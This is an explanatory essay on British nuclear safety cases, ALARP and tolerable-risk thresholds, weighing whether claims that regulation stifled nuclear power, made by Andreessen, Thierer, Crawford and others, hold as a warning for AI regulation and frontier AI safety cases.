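# Nuclear power's regulatory burden as a warning for AI safety regulation

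## Safety cases, ALARP and tolerable risk

Debates about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear power. Some commentators argue that safety regulation made reactors too expensive to build and could do the same to AI, another beneficial technology. Some who disagree reject the comparison because nuclear regulators work to an agreed level of tolerable risk and nobody has agreed on one for AI. Others accept the comparison but think AI regulators should follow the nuclear example.

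The argument depends on a few technical ideas that British practice shows most clearly. The operator of a British reactor has a legal duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also produce a safety case explaining why the plant is safe enough. AI researchers have adopted the safety case just as Britain's nuclear system is facing criticism at home. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton (2025), concluded that regulators often make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the actual risk.

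### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. On a nuclear site, the term covers a whole body of documents. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes their usual arrangement in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of the principles its inspectors apply. A header document makes the overall claims about safety, and lower tiers hold the arguments and evidence for them. The case also sets out the limits within which staff must run the plant, the inspection and maintenance the argument assumes, and the training people need. At the design stage, much of it is a statement of intent. By the time a plant operates, the claims need developed evidence, and the operator has to keep the case up to date as equipment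 ages or the surroundings change.

The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, writes the safety case and is accountable for it. For a power station this is the company that holds the nuclear site licence, and it cannot pass the responsibility to its contractors. A standard condition of the licence requires an "adequate" safety case. ONR's inspectors judge whether it is adequate by sampling, with more effort where the risk is higher or less certain.

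The regulator assesses the safety case but is not supposed to be its main reader. In its consultation paper on the new principles, ONR (2026) describes safety cases as primarily for operators, meaning the managers who make decisions about the plant and the staff who work on it. Practice has moved away from this somewhat. Ministers complained in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to Fingleton, that safety cases are excessively detailed and function as tools of regulatory compliance. ONR had its own reform under way by June, when it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that a single guide for inspectors would replace two older ones.

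The safety case is part of goal-based regulation, in which the regulator states a general aim, usually with some test of reasonableness, and the dutyholder chooses a method and defends the choice. Prescriptive regulation fixes a definite objective, such as a maximum radiation dose, or the means of reaching it. Real systems mix the two; British radiation law, for example, sets fixed dose limits and also imposes a duty to restrict exposure below those limits so far as is reasonably practicable.

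*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The reasoning was that a regulator can set goals, but the people who build and run a dangerous system know best how to meet them, particularly in an industry that changes faster than its standards. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and its operators of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

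Even after sixty years, it is hard to establish how well safety cases work. Habli and his co-authors, who advocate safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusive evidence of their value. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to one way they can fail, which is by becoming paperwork that does little for safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shortage of empirical evidence, but adds that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

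### Tolerable risk

Arguing that a plant is "safe enough" requires some idea of how much risk is too much. The British answer came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, noticed that the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state utility behind the project, and the government's nuclear inspectorate were using different safety criteria. According to an assessment document on ONR's website, he recommended that they remove the avoidable inconsistencies and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish its thinking on risk assessment for discussion. HSE did so in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. In 2001 it extended the approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and ONR still links its decision-making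 to that document.

HSE divided risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks, at the top, are too high even for people in the most dangerous occupations, such as offshore fishing. Broadly acceptable risks, at the bottom, are comparable to the ones most people run when they cross a road or take a train. Risks in between are tolerable if the dutyholder has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" here means that society is generally willing to live with the risk to secure some benefit.

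The 2001 document gave figures for the boundaries. For workers, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable. For members of the public, who did not choose the job and are not paid for it, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups.

ONR translated this scheme into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites, each with two markers. Risks above the Basic Safety Level are unacceptable, and those below the Basic Safety Objective count as broadly acceptable. In the 2026 draft, the Basic Safety Level for any one person's risk of death from a radiation accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the Basic Safety Objective is 1 in a million. The figures are stricter for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Some other targets set a lower permitted frequency for each larger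 dose. An accident that gives someone outside the site up to 1 millisievert (the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources) may be predicted to happen as often as once a year without breaching the Basic Safety Level. For a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, the figure is once in 10,000 years.

Inspectors use these numbers as guidance, and the numbers have no legal force of their own. If a plant's risk is above a Basic Safety Level, inspectors are likely to examine it closely and may order it to stop. An old plant may keep running for a while if its operator can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once the risk is below the lower marker.

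ONR proposes to replace the lower markers, the Basic Safety Objectives, with "regulatory focus levels", so that nobody mistakes them for targets that a dutyholder must reach. It would also raise several of the values, including the yearly dose for a person off the site, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, and for employees who do not work directly with radiation, from 0.1 to 0.5. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version. Part of the framework was still unsettled when the consultation began. The government had asked an expert panel to report by June on how the nuclear sector applies the idea of tolerable risk, but ONR was still waiting for the findings in late July.

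### The ALARP test

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", but ONR applies the same tests to both. Every employer in Great Britain has this duty, not only those in nuclear power. Radiation protection elsewhere uses ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR treats as broadly equivalent. For example, ONR based its draft principles on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Where the agency calls for the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved, ONR writes "reasonably practicable".

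The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a coal-mining case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, condenses it to two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? A dutyholder may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It may not refuse because the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the benefit. Nor may it refuse because it cannot afford the measure, since ONR holds rich and poor dutyholders to the same standard.

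This duty is legally separate from the three regions of risk. A plant can be well within the broadly acceptable region while its operator is in breach for not making some cheap improvement. Inspectors will probably take no action, but the duty still applies. An operator can also do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk.

Most ALARP decisions are made without calculation. Dutyholders and inspectors start from relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that usually bring a given kind of risk down to ALARP. It can come from approved codes of practice, which carry the most weight in court, from regulators' guidance, from national and international standards, or from unwritten custom in an industry. ONR insists that "good" means good enough, not best. A dutyholder is legally free to do something else, but ONR does not usually accept less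 protection than current good practice gives. The operator of an old plant therefore has to compare it with modern standards, including those introduced after it was built, and make the improvements that are still reasonably practicable. For new or unusual risks there may be little good practice to draw on, and then the dutyholder has to argue the case in much more detail.

When a dutyholder does put numbers on the comparison, it takes this form. The dutyholder must adopt a measure unless

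cost > (disproportion factor) × (deaths averted) × (value of preventing a death)

With a disproportion factor of 1, this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is worth having if its benefit at least equals its cost. A higher factor gives more weight to safety.

An invented example shows how much the factor affects what an operator must spend. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant that will run for 40 years, and that it exposes each of them to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 40 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. A new safety system that halved the yearly risk would avert 0.2 deaths. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £0.4 million. At a factor of 1, the operator would have to install the system only if it cost no more than £0.4 million. At a factor of 10, it would have to spend up to £4 million to avert the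 same 0.2 deaths.

The £2 million is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. ONR gives no value in its ALARP guide, but notes there that figures exist for different degrees of harm and that it follows HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The example is also too simple for reactors, because if an accident could spread beyond the site, the benefit usually includes the clean-up and wider economic damage avoided as well as the deaths.

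No statute or judgment sets the factor. The figures that ONR still cites come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. The people in the example face a risk in the middle of the tolerable region, so on Locke's figures the limit could be anywhere from £0.8 million to £4 million. A £2 million system might therefore be compulsory or optional, depending on the factor chosen. The UK government said in March 2026 that it would define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry, and that it intended to finalise any changes before the end of the year.

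ONR treats the ALARP test as mainly qualitative and does not let a dutyholder rest its argument on cost-benefit analysis alone. A dutyholder also may not use such an analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as good. The formula therefore explains the logic of ALARP reasonably well, but it does not describe most of the daily work of inspectors and engineers.

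### Safety cases for AI

The proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, gathered support in 2024. Buhl and her co-authors, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, kept the engineering definition and divided a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. They stressed that a safety case is about outcomes, so a developer cannot just list the tests it ran or the standards it followed. The developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and explain why the tests and standards show that it is safe enough.

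Their sketch of a case for a model of that period argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which they call an inability argument. The developer would list dangerous capabilities with the help of experts, test the model for each one, and report what outside testers found. The case would allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond those limits it would expire, and the developer would have to write a new one.

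The division of labour partly resembles the nuclear one. The developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to release the model. But the reviewer may be inside the company, and the decision-maker may be the company's own board. Buhl and colleagues discuss safety cases both as a form of self-regulation, in which nobody has ONR's role, and as something a regulator could require.

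Governments and companies were also moving towards safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic's outline of policies for highly capable models included "affirmative cases", and that Google DeepMind's plans included a safety case to be checked by red teams, people who try to break the safeguards. AISI's researchers said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for these more advanced models. They thought tests showing a lack of dangerous capabilities were enough for existing models, but that more capable ones might need different arguments, for which theory and practice did not yet exist. The sketches were meant to find these gaps. One sketch might, for example, work through how a red team would attack the controls around a model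 and specify exactly what the attackers are allowed to do.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York, engineers who had worked on safety cases in older industries, saw a weakness in how the frontier AI work mostly examines a model's capabilities in isolation, whereas traditional safety cases cover a system in the setting where it is used. For example, a model could help a non-expert develop a biological threat, but the harm also requires a person with hostile intent and access to materials. A claim about the model's "capability" therefore already contains assumptions about society, and they want the safety case to state those assumptions openly. They propose combining an argument about the general-purpose model with arguments about models trained for a specific purpose, the wider system around them, and the ethics of using it. By 2025 AISI had come to a similar view. In a report that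 Habli and colleagues quote, it said that a frontier AI safety case should cover more than the technical system.

None of these proposals imposes an ALARP duty merely by using the term "safety case". Buhl and her co-authors allow the objective to be a fixed threshold, and their example is a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer that proved this would have completed its case, without having to consider whether spending modestly more could make the event even less likely. (It is disputed whether anyone has agreed on such a threshold for AI.) The York authors do ask for risk reduction to be proportionate, but they mean trade-offs between safety and other values such as fairness and human autonomy, and they do not adopt the rule of gross disproportion.

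The invented plant's neighbours face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If the safety case had to prove only that the plant meets that limit, the operator could leave out the new safety system. It has to consider spending up to £4 million because the 1974 Act imposes the ALARP duty and ONR expects a nuclear safety case to show that the operator has met it. Many British employers have the same duty but never write a safety case. A government could require safety cases from AI developers and hold them to a fixed threshold, to ALARP, or to some other standard.

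## The warning that AI could be regulated like nuclear power

People who treat nuclear power as a warning for AI usually have an American regulator in mind, not ONR. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States, and its critics hold it responsible for how few American utilities have built since the 1970s. They argue that an AI regulator would do the same kind of damage. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but their versions fit together roughly like this:

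1. Nuclear power offered a very large benefit, in the form of plentiful electricity without smoke or carbon emissions.
2. The public blames a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but never for a plant that nobody built.
3. Regulators therefore kept demanding more safety, and seldom less, until new plants no longer paid.
4. Hardly anyone noticed the loss, because nobody can point to the electricity that a missing plant would have supplied.
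5. AI regulators would face the same pressures, and AI has more to offer than nuclear power did, so the loss would be greater.

### Who makes the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the angriest version of this warning. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claimed that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. He called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". As he uses the term, the principle forbids a new technology until somebody proves it harmless. His account of its origin is doubtful, since historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, particularly on clean air. He thinks that slowing AI down will also cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI would have saved, had it been built, is "a form of murder".

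In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend that line. Andreessen answered with the history of nuclear power. He said President Nixon had wanted 1,000 new reactors under a plan called Project Independence but also created the NRC, which then approved no new plant for 40 years. Millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and similar fuels burned at home, and Andreessen counts those deaths among the consequences of failing to spread modern energy. He expects limits on AI to cause equally invisible deaths by delaying medical advances. Pethokoukis agreed, and added that some opponents of nuclear power now want to pause AI.

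Parts of this history are wrong. Gerald Ford signed the law that created the NRC in October 1974, two months after Nixon resigned, and the new agency took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission. It approved new construction until 1978, and then not again until 2012. For most of the years in between, no utility applied to build, so the gap does not show that the NRC was turning plants away. Its demands may still have discouraged utilities from applying by raising costs.

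Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, contrasts the precautionary principle with "permissionless innovation" in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft he published on the Technology Liberation Front blog. Under permissionless innovation, people may try new things by default and the law deals with harm afterwards. Thierer worries mainly that precautionary rules prevent learning. Engineers improve a technology by building it, seeing what fails and building it again, so a rule that forbids the early attempts also prevents the later, safer and cheaper versions. He quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thinks regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

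In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer called nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution had put "out of existence". He compared it with proposals to limit the computing power that AI developers may use, which he called a "war on computation". Nuclear power still supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, so "out of existence" is an exaggeration, though a defensible one if he meant new construction in the United States.

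The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes a broader version of this warning. It argues that no central authority can foresee the risks of a new technology better than the millions of people who use and sell it. It says governments wrongly assumed they could with railroads, radio, electricity, telephony, airlines and nuclear power, and would do even worse with AI. The list somewhat weakens the warning. Electricity and air travel grew enormously under close regulation, so regulation does not usually stifle an industry the way it is said to have stifled nuclear power.

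The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a version of the warning in which the harm begins with an accident (CNAS, 2025). Germany decided after the Fukushima accident of 2011 to shut down all 17 of its nuclear plants. It has since done so and become more dependent on Russian fossil fuels. But if public reaction to an accident is what ruins a technology, its supporters have a strong reason to want rules that prevent the first bad accident, although Andreessen would not draw that conclusion.

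### Why regulators would keep asking for more

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies and promotes technological progress, gives the most developed account of why safety demands rise. He attributes the rise to regulators' incentives, not bad character. An agency suffers when something it approved does harm, but not when lives are lost while it delays something useful. Removing an existing rule also looks like not caring about safety. He calls the result a ratchet, because demands go up easily and rarely come down.

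His clearest example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1906 Congress gave the FDA's predecessor the power to punish drug companies that sold fraudulent products, but not to review drugs before sale. A liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically. Then thalidomide, a tranquilliser that pregnant women took for morning sickness, harmed some 10,000 infants in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 by lengthening the review to 180 days, ending automatic approval, and also requiring proof that drugs work. That last requirement had nothing to do with thalidomide, but a senator who already wanted it used the scandal to pass his bill.

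Two of Crawford's other examples fit his explanation less well, because neither involves a government regulator who fears blame for an accident. Environmental impact statements for US federal projects began at under ten typed pages and grew far longer, mostly because opponents of the projects sued over missing detail and won. At Google, a former employee counted more than 15 approvals for a minor change to a minor product. These cases suggest that procedures accumulate for many reasons, which would make the ratchet more general than his explanation of it.

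Crawford blames the nuclear industry's problems on the rapid growth of regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He presents this as a case against the NRC, although the Atomic Energy Commission was still the regulator at the time. He considers ALARA a perfect illustration of one-sided incentives, since it names no level of radiation exposure that is low enough. But he accepts that ALARA is not the single root cause of the industry's problems, and notes that other countries and the US Navy adopted the same principle, with some interpreting it more sensibly. So a similar duty can have quite different results depending on who applies it.

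Crawford argues that if nuclear power had stayed on its 1960s growth path, it would have come to supply roughly all the electricity the world now uses. A reader who checked the underlying paper pointed out that steady growth would have reached only about 25 per cent. Crawford replied that he was using the paper's other projection, in which growth continues to accelerate as it did from 1960 to 1976. That projection gives almost 3 terawatts by the mid-2010s, compared with average world use of about 3.2 terawatts in 2021. His figure follows from the projection, but it requires the acceleration to last another four decades, which few industries manage.

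Another reader asked why, if the NRC was the main obstacle, Mexico had not built cheap, lightly regulated reactors along its northern border and sold the electricity to Americans. The answer on Roots of Progress came from *Nuclear costs* (1992), in which Gordon MacKerron argued that once the United States had tightened its standards, other governments found it hard to defend lower ones for reactors of a similar design. This is plausible, particularly because many countries bought their reactors from American firms. It also makes Crawford's claim harder to test, because it leaves no unregulated country for comparison.

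AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* accepts most of this account, including the ratchet and its effects abroad, but is less alarming. It agrees that nuclear regulation probably slowed American economic growth. But a pessimist in 1978 might have expected nuclear war, economic collapse or a police state. Instead, reactors in the United States became expensive. Someone can therefore accept the whole account of nuclear regulation and still expect the results of overregulating AI to be disappointing rather than catastrophic.

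### Why software escaped

AI is software, and software has mostly avoided the ratchet. One of Crawford's readers asked him why. Companies sell insecure products, criminals take them over, and the companies suffer little beyond embarrassment. Neither Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, nor NotPetya, a destructive computer virus, led to the creation of a software regulator. Cars and medical devices already have regulators, but even there, security researchers have shown that they can hack the products and no ratchet has started. The reader's best guess was that nothing bad enough had happened yet, but that explanation did not satisfy him because an attack on hospitals had already killed someone fairly directly.

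Andreessen argues that the computing industry got "a free pass" because people fear big things. A dam or a large aeroplane can look threatening, while a microchip is too small to see and code has no physical presence. He thinks this is now ending, as the fears people once had about atomic power spread to computers.

Pethokoukis attributes it to policy. In *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, he praises Washington's decision in the 1990s to leave the internet largely alone, and quotes Thierer's observation that America has no Federal Computer Commission. On this account, a government can decline to create such an agency, and Washington once did so with good results. He is much less hopeful about undoing existing rules, and complains that Congress has made only small changes to the 1970 environmental review law in half a century.

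These explanations imply different forecasts. If software escaped strict regulation because it killed few people, AI regulation would start ratcheting up after a deadly accident, regardless of earlier arguments about innovation. If software escaped because Washington chose restraint, the outcome for AI is still open. None of the three explanations supports the idea that every powerful technology gets its own NRC, and anyone who uses nuclear power to predict AI's future has to explain why software is the exception.

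### Three complaints about nuclear regulation

"Nuclear power was overregulated" can mean that the rules cost too much, that they came too early, or that the regulator had the wrong incentives. Writers often switch between these meanings, although an AI regulator would need to do something different to avoid each problem.

People who complain about cost are objecting to particular rules, and the remedy is to compare each rule's cost with the harm it prevents. Thierer demands this comparison when he tells critics of AI to prove their case with proper risk analysis. In British terms, it might mean a lower disproportion factor, which would let operators refuse more of the expensive measures but leave them with a regulator, a safety case and a duty to reduce risk. Expensive AI rules could pass such a test if they prevented enough harm. One member of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the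 most effective ways of doing good, reasoned this way in an online discussion. He thought that society had harmfully overregulated nuclear power, and he wanted an ordinary balance of costs and benefits for AI. He added that the costs of AI might include a significant chance of human extinction.

The claim that regulation came too early is a claim that regulators knew too little. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Wiblin in a podcast interview that nobody yet knows enough about AI's shape and economics to govern it. Early rules might address rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or regulate models by the computing power used to train them when it would be better to regulate companies. They could also create agencies that AI interests then capture. This implies waiting, or writing rules that are easy to change.

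Nuclear history gives this claim little support. The United States had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, and the industry's early boom took place under that system. Crawford dates the damage to more than a decade later. Thierer cites better evidence for the danger of early rules, a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated only once. But a rule that is never updated doesn't get stricter either, so the survey is evidence of outdated rules rather than of the ratchet.

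If the problem is the regulator's incentives, careful drafting will not help much, because the agency will tighten even a good rule. Crawford concludes that advance review and approval is a broken model, and favours liability instead. In the early twentieth century, changes in American law made it easier for injured factory workers to get compensation. This gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90 per cent.

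His readers found problems with liability too. Worries about lawsuits took a Lyme disease vaccine off the market even though it had passed its safety review. Courts can do nothing worse to a company than bankrupt it, so a company has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost ten times its assets or a thousand times. One reader thought making OpenAI liable for everything its model does would slow AI greatly, perhaps more than ethics review boards slow science. Crawford agreed that lawmakers would have to decide carefully who is liable for what, and noted that telephone companies are not liable for crimes planned by telephone.

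Andreessen and Thierer also warn that large AI companies may want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. Andreessen compares these companies to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it, and predicts a permanent cartel of two to four firms. This is plausible, but in nuclear power, regulation is said to have made building unprofitable for established firms too. The nuclear case is therefore evidence of a regulator that nobody in the industry can satisfy. Evidence that big companies would capture an AI regulator has to come from elsewhere, such as banking, which Andreessen also mentions.

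### What the critics would still allow

Very few of these writers want AI to have no rules at all. Andreessen comes closest, with a manifesto that lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology. But in *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation published by his investment firm, a16z, he proposed regulating the uses of AI and not the technology itself. A company that designed a drug with AI would still need FDA approval. His proposal therefore relies on an agency that Crawford presents as a leading example of the ratchet. Andreessen seems partly aware of this problem, since he also worried in that conversation that existing licensing rules would keep AI out of medicine and education.

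Thierer opposes most new rules made in advance. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, write that libertarians like him favour enforcing existing law and encouraging the industry to regulate itself through "soft law". He particularly objects to licensing, under which developers would need the government's permission to train the most capable models. According to the TIME article excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he thinks it would take "Orwellian" surveillance to catch unlicensed developers, and doubts that China would follow the same rules. In R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, his study of international proposals, he rejects proposals for a global regulator or a pause, but accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses.

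He also allows for precaution in extreme cases, but his wording of the exception varies. In his 2022 essay, he reserved the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought that autonomous weapons qualified, and that civilian nuclear technology needed some limits too. In the later R Street interview, the list ends with "and catastrophic" and so uses "and" where the essay used "or". An unlikely catastrophe from frontier AI could justify strict controls if one of these features is enough, but not if all of them are required, because the harm would then also have to be probable and immediate. Most of the disagreement about frontier AI is over dangers that would be catastrophic but whose probability nobody knows.

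R Street Institute reports that by September 2025 Thierer had told a House subcommittee that Congress should quickly legislate a national framework for AI, in place of a patchwork of state laws. The Daily Economy's article instead regards experiments by the states as federalism working properly. Both draw on the failure of nuclear regulation, so that example evidently does not settle who should make the rules.

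Crawford's objection is narrower than Thierer's or Andreessen's. He opposes requiring approval in advance and wants another way to hold people responsible for the harm they cause. His criticism would apply to a safety case that a developer had to submit before release if a regulator could block the release, but it might not apply to one that a court examined after an accident.

### Doubts about the comparison

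In reply to the manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) argued that Andreessen had picked the wrong energy technology. After generous early help from governments, solar power went from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts of new capacity a year, nearly as much as the capacity of all the world's nuclear plants. The comparison somewhat overstates the case, since a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors. Cheap solar power in the 2020s also doesn't make up for fifty years of burning coal, though it does make the loss look less permanent than Andreessen suggests.

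Two other effective altruists argued online about whether the comparison is any good. One had repeatedly heard podcast guests say that regulation killed nuclear power and that nobody should do the same to AI. He thought this had become a reflex, and that it oversimplified the history to the point of being misleading. The other replied that effective altruists who had worked on nuclear power did not claim that regulation was the only cause. He thought the podcast guests' account was basically correct as history, if a little stylised, because overregulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive.

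The first writer conceded the historical point, then asked what would happen if AI repeated that history literally. Governments would keep changing the rules, and developers would have to abandon large training runs halfway through. AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers. The experts would leave, and when governments relaxed the rules, nobody would remember how to build large models cheaply. He doubted that people who use the comparison mean this. He thought vaccine delays were a better warning, because a nuclear industry that has stopped building is unusually hard to restart.

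His scenario does seem far-fetched for AI as a whole, but the warning doesn't depend on it. A rule that kept a useful medical AI system off the market for five years would do harm even if the AI industry flourished. That harm is much closer to Crawford's complaint about the FDA than to what happened to the reactor builders. The comparison with nuclear power adds the more dramatic claim that regulation can stop an industry from growing and leave it unable to recover.

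Nearly all of this debate concerns American regulators. Published attempts to apply the 2025 nuclear review or British criticism of ALARP to AI are hard to find, though some may exist. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises efforts to weaken nuclear oversight so that reactors can power AI data centres. If those efforts succeed, they will be evidence that a sufficiently powerful industry can reverse the regulatory ratchet.

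Thierer's objection to the precautionary principle is hard to apply to Britain, because ALARP does not require an operator to prove that its plant is harmless. Crawford's argument about incentives might apply better, since ONR's inspectors could also expect to be blamed for an accident but not for a plant that was never built.

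## How safety demands grew under ALARP, and whether AI safety cases would follow

British nuclear regulation provides a more specific warning than the American critics do. In the 2025 nuclear review, Fingleton concluded that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, pushing risks and radiation doses lower even when the benefit is negligible or the cost is disproportionate. Like Crawford, he blames incentives, complaining in his covering letter to the Prime Minister of a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". The government accepted all 47 of his recommendations, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).

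The basic duty dates from 1974, so a new law does not explain why the demands grew. Fingleton thinks operators and inspectors came to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". He traces the effect through particular numbers, rules and pieces of equipment, so we can ask about each one whether AI safety cases would go the same way.

### The public dose objective

Fingleton's most precise example is the Basic Safety Objective for the dose that people outside a nuclear site receive in a year of normal operation. The calculation starts from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in a million a year. The standard estimate in radiation protection is that each sievert of dose adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. Dividing one by the other gives the objective:

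0.000001 deaths a year ÷ 0.05 deaths per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts a year, or 0.02 millisieverts

The division works only if the 5 per cent estimate holds for very small doses. Radiation authorities assume it does, because they use the linear no-threshold model, in which harm is proportional to dose, however small. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, supports the model but acknowledges that the effects of low doses are uncertain.

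The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year (published estimates vary slightly), or 135 times the objective, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, which has more natural radon, the average is 8.3. A single transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08, equal to four years at the objective. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3.

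Fingleton infers that 0.02 millisieverts a year is well below what people would consider broadly acceptable. The comparison with background radiation does not quite prove this. If the risk is 5 per cent per sievert, the background dose of 2.7 millisieverts a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is worse than the 1 in 10,000 that HSE calls unacceptable for the public. Either that risk model exaggerates the harm from small doses, or people accept risks from rocks and X-rays that they would not accept from a power station. Holding a power station to a stricter standard than background radiation would be reasonable, but that alone does not justify a standard 135 times stricter.

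Defenders of the objective say inspectors use it only to decide when to stop, so nobody has to meet it. Fingleton answers that ONR also described the objectives in its principles as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that operators and inspectors came to treat them as real targets. An engineer who read that phrase and knew the ALARP duty still applies below the objective could easily conclude that 0.02 was the most a new plant should emit.

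Some targets also became stricter. When the nuclear regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. It said its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

The formula cannot explain these cuts, since neither the 1 in a million nor the 5 per cent depends on how well the industry is doing. The targets that were cut probably never followed the formula. For example, the objective for employees who work with radiation is 1 millisievert a year. At 5 per cent per sievert, that dose carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

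In Crawford's ratchet, requirements tighten when an accident frightens legislators, but here they tightened because operators had succeeded in reducing radiation doses and the regulator then treated the lower doses as the new normal. An operator that expects this has a reason not to do better than the rules require.

ONR chose its proposed new off-site figure, 0.1 millisieverts, after considering the doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately anyone can measure such small doses. At 5 per cent per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts is a risk of 5 in a million a year. The draft containing this figure still puts the broadly acceptable boundary at 1 in a million. ONR would therefore be raising the figure without a new estimate of the risk, much as the others were lowered. The proposal suggests that the ratchet can be reversed, although even getting to a proposal took a review commissioned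 by the Prime Minister.

### How one plant's features become the next plant's rules

Relevant good practice is supposed to save operators from arguing everything from first principles, but Fingleton found that it had become a source of new demands. When a new plant has a feature that earlier plants lacked, its safety case explains why the feature is good. Inspectors and designers then treat the feature as normal, and the next plant has to include it or explain why not. He noticed that some people in the industry mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice", as though the regulator had prescribed it.

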